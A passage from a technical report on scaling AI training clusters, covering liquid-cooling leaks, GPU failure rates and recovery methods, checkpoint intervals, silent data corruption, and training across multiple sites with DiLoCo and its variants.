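Early reports attributed leaks to manifolds, quick connectors and hoses from outside suppliers. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that suppliers had solved the leaks and overheating (cited in 3DTested's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*). But the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes described persistent leaks in customers' data centres that year, mainly at quick connectors that had passed factory stress tests (cited in Tom's Hardware's *Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September*). The reports may both be right, because plumbing and water pressure vary from site to site, and a rack can pass every factory test and still leak after installation. Operators responded by running more leak tests and shutting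 down small sections at a time.

Meta cools the compute racks at its 150 MW site without water from the building. Each compute rack has two neighbouring racks that cool its liquid with air. Meta also split each 72-GPU scale-up domain between two compute racks, so each domain takes up six racks, including the cooling racks. The cooling racks add only about 3% to the power but take up a lot of floor space.

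### Rubin and warmer coolant

The GB200 rack used fans to cool some parts. The Rubin generation has no fans and cools every component with liquid, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), an article on NVIDIA's blog. The coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. An NVIDIA executive gave the same inlet temperature for the GB200 in 2024.

Warm coolant saves power because heat flows from it into the outside air whenever the air is cooler than the coolant. The building then needs only dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators, and can leave its chillers off. The power the chillers would have used can go to more GPUs.

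How much power this saves depends on the climate. One NVIDIA director told Parker that some sites might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year. According to NVIDIA's more cautious planning guide, a site in Ireland should need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, but a site in Arizona may need it for much of the year, with chillers in the hottest weather.

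## Hardware failures and recovery

In synchronous training, one broken part can stop every accelerator in the job. If parts fail independently, their failure rates add up, so

time between failures of the job ≈ time between failures of one part ÷ number of parts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. That is one every 3.1 hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. A single GPU, with its share of the server, network and software, would run for nearly six years between interruptions. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes.

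The hardware in that run failed at a fairly typical rate. GPU faults caused 58.7% of the interruptions, or one per 86,000 GPU-hours. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one fault every 80,000 to 100,000 hours as typical for a GPU.

### Estimates for 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, considerably fewer than the Llama 3 rate of 3.8, with eight GPUs per server. At the later job's rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes. But Salpekar and colleagues give an interval of 18 minutes, which they use to estimate that such a job would make progress only 44% of the time. That interval implies 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the measured rate, and they do not explain the difference.

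The 18-minute figure may come from an older projection. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) fitted a failure model to 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100 GPUs. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) quotes a projection of 0.23 hours between failures for a job on 131,072 GPUs, which scales to 18 minutes at 100,000.

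Newer GPUs are not necessarily more reliable. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 B200 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days, or about one per 39,000 GPU-hours. The sample is small, and some of those failures were only slowdowns.

| Basis of the estimate | GPUs | Time between failures | Scaled to 100,000 GPUs | Effective training time with a 10-minute recovery |
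|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection quoted by Kim and colleagues | 131,072 | 0.23 hours | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 504 | 78 hours | 23 minutes | 57% |
| Llama 3 run | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes | 80% |

Meta's 44% is therefore at the pessimistic end. It is also based on evenly spaced failures. If failures arrive at random, some gaps are too short for a restart to finish, but others are much longer than 18 minutes. The job would then make progress e^(−10/18), or 57%, of the time.

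### What fails

Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions on the 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| HBM | 22.9% |
| Devices on PCIe, the links between a server's CPU and its other parts | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in collective operations | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 6.2% |
| Operating-system faults | 5.8% |
| Server reboots | 5.6% |
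| Numerical errors, including silent data corruption | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 4.4% |
| Other | 2.9% |

Faulty GPU arithmetic used to be the main cause of interruptions, until Meta fixed specific faults and began aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Memory then became the main cause. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s with 96 GB of HBM had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 GB. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which may account for much of the increase. Switches and cables caused only 5.3% of the interruptions, so protocols that tolerate link faults can prevent only a small share of them, plus perhaps some of the timeouts.

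A faulty server has to be removed from the pool before the job restarts, or the job will soon fail again. Kokolis and colleagues describe health checks that run on every server every five minutes and remove any server with a problem such as an unresponsive GPU. These checks matter more for larger jobs. If one server in 10,000 has an undetected fault, a job on 12,500 servers has only a 29% chance of including no faulty servers.

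### How often to save

A job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, the optimizer's data and the job's position in the training text. A checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model takes up more than 500 GB, according to Zhao and colleagues. To save one, many systems first copy the data from the GPUs to the servers' main memory, which interrupts training briefly, and then write it to storage in the background.

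Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeated work. Suppose each save stops training for δ seconds, the job saves every τ seconds, and failures come M seconds apart on average. Saving takes about δ/τ of the time. A failure happens on average halfway between two saves, so the job repeats τ/2 seconds of work per failure. The combined loss is

δ/τ + τ/(2M)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

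τ = √(2δM)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly interval. The loss is then √(2δ/M).

If a save takes 10 seconds and failures come 3.1 hours apart, as in the Llama 3 run, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes and the loss is 4%. With a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval falls to about 2.5 minutes and the loss rises to 14%. Zhao and colleagues report that large jobs typically save every 30 minutes. That would be far too infrequent with failures 18 minutes apart, because only 19% of 30-minute periods would pass without one.

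Restarts still waste more time than saving and repeated work combined. The mean time between failures, M, is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, so the combined loss from saving and repeated work grows with the square root of that number. The loss from restarts is the restart time divided by M, so it grows at least in proportion to the number of GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, a ten-minute restart every 18 minutes takes up 56% of the time, four times the 14% lost to saving and repeated work. Meta's figure of 44% effective training time accounts only for restarts. Including the other losses would lower it to about 35%.

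### Why a restart takes ten minutes

Salpekar and colleagues timed each stage of a restart at several GPU counts. If a job returns all its GPUs to Meta's cloud and requests a new set, it can wait up to five minutes. Keeping a few spare GPUs ready avoids most of that wait. NCCL, the communication library, must then reconnect all the GPUs. Even with Meta's faster version, this step took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step also takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load data.

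Connection time rose about 12-fold when the number of GPUs rose sixfold. Failures also become more frequent as GPUs are added, so the share of time lost to restarts grows faster than the number of GPUs. Tests of this size are too expensive to repeat often, so the timings are less certain than they would be for smaller jobs.

### How Meta keeps the rest of the machine running

Meta's solution is to restart only the copy of the model that failed. The 12 copies in its 98,000-GPU test exchanged data only when they summed their gradients, so one could stop while the other 11 continued.

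NCCL can't easily drop one copy, because it fixes the members of a collective operation at the start. It also relies on GPUs to control the communication, and they are poorly suited to complicated decisions about errors. Meta therefore wrote its own all-reduce for the exchange between copies, in which CPUs track the members and handle errors while GPUs move and add the data. If a GPU receives nothing from its counterpart in another copy for 60 seconds, its CPU drops that copy and forms a new ring without it. In a test with 16 members and 1 GB messages, Meta's all-reduce reached 45.5 GB/s and NCCL reached 44.3 GB/s.

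A failure during an all-reduce can leave some GPUs with complete sums and others without. Before updating the parameters, the software therefore checks that every GPU in a copy has finished. If any has not, the whole copy discards its gradients and repeats the step. A copy that falls behind this way rejoins the others by the same method as a failed copy.

Meanwhile, the failed copy gets replacement GPUs and restarts. By the time it has loaded a saved state, the others would normally have completed more steps. Meta avoids this problem by having the returning copy load the current state from the healthy copies during a training step, while contributing a gradient of zero. If the failed copy is ready to return at the start of step 100, it spends that step fetching the parameters and optimizer data that the healthy copies held after step 99, which do not change until the step ends. When the copies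 sum their gradients, the returning copy's zeros leave the total unchanged, and it receives the same total as the others. It then applies the same update to the same state, so all 12 copies are identical at the start of step 101.

The transfer has to finish within about 20 seconds to avoid delaying the other GPUs. Each healthy GPU writes its state to its server's main memory, and the returning GPUs fetch it from there without using the network that carries training traffic. They spread their requests over the healthy copies to avoid overloading any one of them. Meta still saves to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, but it needs those checkpoints only if the whole job fails.

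In the test on 98,000 GPUs, engineers stopped one copy, and training stalled for about three minutes. Software that prevents sudden changes in power draw caused 45 seconds of this delay, and a bug caused another 45. When the copy rejoined, the others waited about another 100 seconds, partly because its first step was slow. The measured stalls totaled about 4.7 minutes. Meta gives a headline figure of three minutes by assuming that later fixes remove the two 45-second delays, but it had not yet repeated the test.

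With a three-minute stall and a ten-minute repair, 11 of the 12 copies work for the other seven minutes of the repair, so

effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

With the measured stalls, the result is about 72%. The benefit also depends on the failure rate. If failures came every 50 minutes, the new method would raise effective training time from 80% to 93%.

### Whether missing copies harm the model

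When a copy is missing, each step uses fewer examples, which could affect what the model learns. Salpekar and colleagues tested this by training mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of text, using 256 GPUs. In the harshest test, they removed three copies at a time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. Prediction error fluctuated more than in training without failures but ended about the same. Scores on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text followed the same pattern.

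The fluctuations were smaller when the engineers multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by the square root of the share of copies still running. With 11 of 12 copies running, this lowers the learning rate by about 4%.

The test is reassuring but inconclusive for the largest models. The dense model in the 98,000-GPU test was far larger. At that size, a copy would also drop out about every 54 steps and return about 30 steps later, resulting in about 200 failures in 11,000 steps instead of two. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating from 256 GPUs is questionable, but almost no company can afford to repeat full-size runs for comparison.

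### Other ways to recover faster

ByteDance keeps its training synchronous and shortens each restart. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Spare machines are kept ready with their software loaded and their self-tests complete. The system saves a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. It stores each backup outside the group of machines that share the same part of the work, so that removing a suspect group does not destroy both copies of the state. Engineers often change the training code, and the system can delay a change until the next failure so that the job stops only once.

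This result is consistent with Meta's much lower estimate for synchronous training. A job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about ten times as often as one on 9,600. Even if each recovery took the same amount of time, the 3% loss would grow to about 31%.

Zhao and colleagues save each GPU's unique state with almost no overhead by sending it to a neighbour's memory when the training network is idle. Their system also loads this state while it rebuilds the network connections, instead of afterwards. On 128 GPUs, recovery took 29 seconds instead of about 1,000. Recovery may take longer on a machine hundreds of times larger, because connection time grows quickly with size.

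Sometimes the program crashes but the hardware still works. Kim and colleagues keep the model's state in a separate process that survives such a crash, and have a second training program ready on the same GPUs. On clusters of up to 72 A100s, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpointing systems they tested. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with one such crash every ten minutes, effective training time stayed above 95%.

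The overall benefit depends on what share of failures leave the hardware usable. Kim and colleagues cite 22.7% across 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. *MoFa* (2025) estimates that about 30% of failures require only restarting a process, 60% require replacing part of the job's machines or software environment, and 10% require restarting the whole job. If the lower figures are typical of large jobs, most failures will still need spare machines.

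A job can also continue without replacements by dividing the work among the remaining accelerators. *Chameleon* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses among several ways of doing this after each failure. On 32 accelerators, training after a failure stayed within 11% of normal speed.

Operators without such systems lose far more time per failure. On Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. The cluster had 504 GPUs and a failure every 78 hours, so downtime took up only a few percent of the time. With the same recovery times, training on 100,000 GPUs would make almost no progress.

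Inference is easier to recover than training because the parameters don't change. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that moves interrupted conversations to healthy chips and reprocesses their text to rebuild the lost cache. For DeepSeek V3 on 80 chips, recovery took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 for a full restart. If a failed chip held the only copy of some experts, the model could continue without them, and losing one in 32 barely reduced its accuracy.

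### Finding a machine that hangs or slows down

A crash usually leaves an error message that points to a machine, but a hang may leave nothing, because the faulty GPU stops taking part and all the others wait. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a ByteDance job in which every GPU got stuck on communication at almost the same moment. NCCL ended the job ten minutes later without any evidence of the cause. Engineers reproduced the fault only after running another training job for more than six hours. On 100,000 GPUs, the ten-minute wait alone would waste nearly 17,000 GPU-hours.

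Meta's diagnostic tool first finds the collective operation that is holding up all the others, then looks for the GPU that never joined it or joined but made no progress. Engineers tested the tool with about 1,500 artificial faults in jobs on hundreds of GPUs. It identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even on 32,000 GPUs.

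Deng and colleagues track how much data each GPU has prepared, sent and finished sending within a collective operation. At ByteDance, their system detected 90% of problems within 15 seconds and found the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60% of cases. When the exact cause remains unclear, ByteDance removes the whole group of suspect machines. This takes some healthy machines out of service, but thousands of other GPUs don't sit idle during a diagnosis.

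Slow parts are harder to notice because the job still makes progress. A slow GPU often spends less time in collective operations than the others, because it arrives last while they wait for it. Meta's tool uses this pattern to find slow GPUs. Lablup's operators had no speed measurements for individual steps, so they noticed slow servers only by comparing sessions. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

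Standard acceptance tests mainly check whether a part works correctly, so they are little help in finding parts that work but run slowly. *GUARD* reports that GPU burn-in and NCCL tests often miss such parts, and describes a system that combines speed monitoring during training with separate performance tests of each server.

Estimates of the time lost to slowdowns vary widely. *Holmes* reports that on tens of thousands of GPUs, some steps took more than twice as long as normal and delayed training more than outright failures did. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow parts and took an average of 35% longer. At ByteDance, Lin and colleagues traced most slow jobs to an uneven division of work and very few to faulty machines, so replacing hardware in a cluster like that would do little to speed up training.

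### Silent data corruption

Some defective GPUs keep running at full speed but occasionally return a wrong number. This silent data corruption is much rarer than a crash. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta attributed six of the interruptions in Llama 3's training to it, and that Google estimated it occurred once every week or two during Gemini's training.

Better detection finds more incidents. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of monitored ByteDance training jobs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have one incident about every 19 hours. The rate of known incidents in the Llama 3 run was about half as high.

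One wrong gradient can affect the whole machine, because the all-reduce adds it to the total that every copy of the model receives. Meta's method of isolating a failed copy therefore doesn't protect against this error. Frequent checkpoints may not help either, since the job can save the corrupted state many times before anyone notices.

Diagnosis is slow because a defective GPU may get the same calculation wrong only occasionally. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a defective GPU, and only one run went wrong. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs from the same checkpoint, several of which had sudden jumps in prediction error at different steps. A software bug would usually appear at the same point each time. Engineers still tend to suspect software first and can spend weeks looking for a bug that isn't there.

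At Meta, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held those parameters.

Testing GPUs before use is not enough. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Some faults appeared only with particular operations and ranges of numbers. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year afterwards, which suggests ageing was a major cause.

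ByteDance therefore checks calculations during training. The check used by Lei and colleagues relies on the fact that if C = A × B, the row sums of C must equal A times the row sums of B. For n × n matrices, the number of operations is proportional to n² for the check and n³ for the multiplication itself. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic can hide an error, so the check uses the more precise 32-bit totals that the GPU produces before rounding.

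Another check adds even less overhead. When the training software recomputes intermediate results to save memory, the system compares them with the originals. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents. When the matrix check finds something suspicious, the GPU repeats the calculation later, when it would otherwise be idle. Together, the checks slowed training by 0.86%. When Lei and colleagues tested eight machines known to be defective, their system caught all eight and the manufacturer's diagnostics caught two. The comparison favours their system somewhat, because all eight machines had passed stress tests before entering service.

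Once engineers suspect corruption, they can find the faulty GPU by repeating the work. Zheng and colleagues split the cluster into two halves and give both the same data from the same checkpoint. If healthy GPUs always add numbers in the same order, the two results should match bit for bit, and engineers can trace any difference to the faulty group. The job then resumes without that group while engineers look for the individual GPU. ByteDance has used this method in 40 incidents, and it cut diagnosis time from days to less than an hour. Keeping the order of operations fixed changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

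A simpler remedy is to discard a suspicious update and repeat the training step. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found this effective on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It should work well for occasional errors, but not for a GPU that produces the same error every time.

Not every error harms the model. Tyagi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models 7,664 times on 16 GPUs, with a simulated permanent defect in one GPU. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with normal prediction error, and defects that affected no more than 1% of steps did not measurably change that error. But some models with nearly normal prediction error did worse on tests of reading and reasoning, so an operator who watched only the prediction error would have missed the damage.

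## Spreading one training run over several buildings or sites

Power and floor space limit how many accelerators one building can hold. Meta's 150 MW site has 83,000 GB200 GPUs, which is about 1.8 kW per GPU, including its share of the other equipment. At that rate, a million GPUs would need about 1.8 GW. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Companies that rent their GPUs can face the problem much sooner because, according to *GeoPipe* (2025), providers often spread the GPUs they lease over several regions.

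### What distance costs

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so each kilometre adds 5 microseconds in each direction. Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire. A signal takes at least 5.5 milliseconds to travel between them, more than a thousand times the delay between GPUs in one server.

This delay rules out some ways of dividing the work. With tensor parallelism across the two sites, each layer would need two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For a model with 100 layers, that adds at least 400 × 5.5 milliseconds, or 2.2 seconds, to every micro-batch, and a step usually has many micro-batches. With data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients only once per step, so the delay adds a few milliseconds to a 20-second step.

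For data parallelism, bandwidth is the bigger obstacle. Sites typically share regional networks with limited capacity. *GeoPipe* describes dedicated high-bandwidth links as impractical because they are expensive and would often be idle. It instead uses pipeline parallelism between sites, which sends less data. Its test system had 64 Huawei chips in three data centres. The largest AI companies have built dedicated networks anyway.

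### Meta's network of neighbouring buildings

Meta's network joins nearby buildings and can grow to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In each building, one layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones. The third-layer switches in each building link directly to those in every other building, so Meta can add buildings one at a time.

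The delay between buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack and twice the delay between zones. The oversubscription is 1:2.8 both between buildings and between zones, so bandwidth is no scarcer between buildings.

Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building and uses only data parallelism between buildings. If 8,192 GPUs share a model of 2 trillion parameters, each holds about 0.5 GB of two-byte gradients. In a ring of 12 copies, each GPU sends just under twice that. At 36% of a 50 GB/s network card's full bandwidth, this takes about 0.05 seconds of a 20-second step. With this layout, the oversubscription adds almost no time, and one copy can restart while the others continue.

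### Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft opened its Atlanta site in October 2025 and connected it to its Wisconsin site through a dedicated fibre network. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the network's length as 120,000 miles, partly new fibre and partly cables the company had bought years before. The company spread the work over distant sites because of where land and power were available. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that training had to work across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

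Microsoft wants to train one model across several sites in nearly real time, finishing in weeks instead of months. Neither announcement gives the step time or utilisation of a run that used both sites, so they are evidence of investment but don't show whether the approach achieves this goal.

Sites can also do different jobs within one training run. In reinforcement learning, some accelerators generate answers and others train the model on those answers, so the main traffic between the two groups is the updated parameters. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test on a 9-billion-parameter model, with 16 GPUs training in one data centre and eight generating answers in another. Better transfer software shortened each training step from 68 seconds to 60.

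### Training with fewer exchanges

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to train over much slower links. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it separately for many steps before exchanging anything. One round works as follows:

1. All M sites start with the same parameters θ. Each takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, and site m ends with parameters θₘ.
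2. Each site calculates its total change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The sites average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
4. An outer optimizer treats this average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v is the momentum, a running total of past changes, μ (typically 0.9) sets how quickly old changes fade, and η is the outer learning rate. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. Using momentum gives much better results than plain averaging.

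In DiLoCo, the sites exchange data once every H training steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of H. In the original tests, DiLoCo with eight workers performed as well as synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. However, the sites still had to send the whole model at once, and they stopped training until the exchange finished.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of that wait in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. Their version sends a few layers at a time, continues training while the data travels, and compresses each number to four bits. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens using two copies that synchronized every 100 steps. The copies exchanged 1.1 terabytes, compared with 441 for ordinary training, and the final loss (the prediction error) was 2.66 instead of 2.67. They estimated that the run would take 0.88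 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with 109 hours for ordinary training.

### A link between two sites

Suppose two sites train a dense model of 400 billion parameters, with each step taking 20 seconds. Each site first sums its own gradients, so only one set of gradients has to cross the link in each direction.

| Method | Data sent each way | Interval | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, 16 bits | 800 GB | 20 seconds | 320 Gbit/s |
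| DiLoCo, H = 100, 16 bits | 800 GB | 2,000 seconds | 3.2 Gbit/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 4 bits | 200 GB | 2,000 seconds | 0.8 Gbit/s |

Over a 10 Gbit/s link, ordinary training would need 640 seconds of communication for every 20-second step. DiLoCo would stop for 640 seconds after every 2,000 seconds of training, which wastes 24% of the time. The streaming version would transmit for 160 seconds in each 2,000-second round, and could overlap all of it with training.

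The first row agrees well with simulations in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). In those simulations, ordinary training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 26-second steps, needs about 324 Gbit/s to spend 95% of its time computing. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 687 Gbit/s, because a mixture-of-experts model exchanges gradients for all its parameters but uses only some of them to process each token.

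These rates are high for a shared network but not for dedicated fibre. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated 1,000 km of fibre and found that a single wavelength can carry 52 billion 16-bit numbers per second, or about 830 Gbit/s. At that rate, the 400 billion gradients in the example take 7.7 seconds to send. Four wavelengths would reduce this to about 2 seconds, some of which would overlap with the backward pass. A company with its own fibre may therefore be able to train synchronously across two distant sites. DiLoCo is most useful to companies that have only ordinary links.

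### What less frequent exchange does to the model

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Charles and colleagues measured the effect with exchanges every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
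| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In these experiments, loss was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.095, and compute grew with the square of model size. Ordinary training could therefore match the eight-copy result at 2.4 billion parameters with about 20% less compute, and the four-copy result at 10 billion with about 6% less. If the 6% held for larger models, four equal sites would achieve what ordinary training could with the compute of about 3.8 sites.

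Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. Their results show this clearly up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four copies of the model, the gap did not shrink between 2.4 and 10 billion. One set of their fitted curves implies that four copies would beat ordinary training by about 0.4% at 10 billion parameters, but in the actual run they did 0.3% worse than ordinary training. Charles and colleagues tuned the smaller models extensively but trained the largest ones with predicted settings, which may explain some of the difference.

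*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that, for the same amount of compute, final performance gets worse as the number of sites or the interval between synchronizations increases. Longer intervals seem to hurt larger models less. DiLoCo also works with larger batches than ordinary training does, which could ease the limit set by the critical batch size.

### Google's asynchronous version

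In DiLoCo and its streaming version, a slow or broken site still holds up the others at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) removes this dependence. It divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronizes one at every step. A central program, running on CPUs, collects the fragment from whichever copies of the model are ready. It can proceed with one copy, but it waits briefly for others if that will not delay training. Copies that have processed more tokens count for more in the average. Each copy keeps training while the program merges the fragments and sends back the result.

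Asynchronous training also makes it easier to combine sites with different hardware. In a test with eight copies of the model on two generations of TPU, the slowest copies ran 18% behind the fastest, and the engineers added another 10% of variation. Waiting for all eight copies at each exchange left 16% of the computing time unused. The asynchronous version left none unused and got similar benchmark scores.

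Google tested the method on models with up to 9 billion parameters, each trained as eight copies. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, compared with 56.2. It did worse on six of the seven vision tests. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on far more text, 1 trillion tokens, scored almost the same as with ordinary training on both averages. A 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 16 copies than with eight.

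The largest geographical test trained eight copies of a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization, and about as fast as with all eight copies in one data centre. The paper calls the comparison with conventional synchronization somewhat contrived, because a real large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. It reports the speed of this run but not the quality of the model.

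Google also reports a reduction in required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s across eight data centres, but this comes from a simulation with one-second steps. With five-second steps, ordinary training needs only 40 Gbit/s. Frontier runs have longer steps but also much larger models, so neither figure applies to them directly.

### Runs over the public internet

Other groups have trained models on computers connected only by the internet. The largest described in *Covenant-72B* (2026) is the paper's own model, also called Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Earlier ones include INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion. Covenant-72B scored competitively with models of 65 and 70 billion parameters trained on conventional clusters. Those models came from other developers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the slow links.

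*Agora* (2026) describes a run that also split the model over the internet, with each participant holding one pipeline stage. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The training took about 2.6×10^22 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would do in about 11 minutes at 400×10^12 useful FLOP/s each.

### The limits within each site

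DiLoCo reduces the bandwidth that a run needs between sites, but each site still trains its own copy of the model in the ordinary way. The accelerators within a site need fast links for tensor and expert parallelism, exchange gradients at every step and wait for the slowest among them. The simulations by Douillard, Donchev and colleagues leave out communication within a site. DiLoCo therefore lets a company add a second site when the first has no spare power, but it doesn't raise the utilisation of either.

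DiLoCo also needs more memory than ordinary training, which stores three sets of numbers: the parameters and two running averages. DiLoCo adds two more sets, the last shared parameters and the outer optimizer's running total. The streaming version can keep most of this extra data in CPU memory, so a model of 100 billion parameters needs only about 2% more GPU memory.

Compression has little room left to improve. In Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, sending four bits per number raised the loss by 0.09%, but sending two raised it by 32%. Reddy found that a 70-million-parameter language model tolerated one bit early in training, but a much smaller model trained to completion needed five.

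It is unknown how these methods would compare with ordinary training at frontier scale. Among these tests, the largest direct comparison is Google's, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and took about 3×10^22 FLOP. The 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators in the first section would use about 8,000 times as much.

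## How large a single training run can become

A training run can grow only while the extra accelerators have useful work to do. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated this limit in 2024 using a mathematical model of a training run, because a direct test would take millions of GPUs. They looked for the size at which moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

### A simplified run

The network in their model is a stack of L layers. Each layer multiplies its input by two matrices of parameters and does nothing else. Real layers also compare tokens with one another, but matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic. The run lasts three months and uses 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of compute. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with P parameters takes

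6 × P × 20P = 120P² FLOP

GPUs can divide this work using data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, each of which adds traffic. In the table, b is the number of tokens per step, each matrix is d × f, and n is the number of parts each method divides the work into.

| Method | Numbers sent between GPUs per step |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2P(n − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism | about 8bL√(dfn) |
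| Pipeline parallelism | 2bd(n − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n |

Traffic between GPUs grows roughly in proportion to the degree of data or pipeline parallelism, but only with the square root of the degree of tensor parallelism. If bandwidth between GPUs were the only concern, a training run for a dense model on 16 times as many GPUs should therefore use four times as much tensor parallelism and twice as much each of data and pipeline parallelism.

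No method can avoid running training steps and layers in order, because each step needs the parameters from the step before, and each layer needs the output of the layer before.

### Where utilisation starts to fall

The simplest version of the calculation treats a server with eight H100s as one large processor. The server holds a square block from each of a layer's two matrices. Doubling the block's width quadruples the arithmetic the server does for each token but only doubles the data it receives from other servers. At this server's speeds, arithmetic and communication take equal time when the block is about 26,400 numbers wide. The server also has to process about 590 tokens each time it reads the block from memory, or it will wait for memory.

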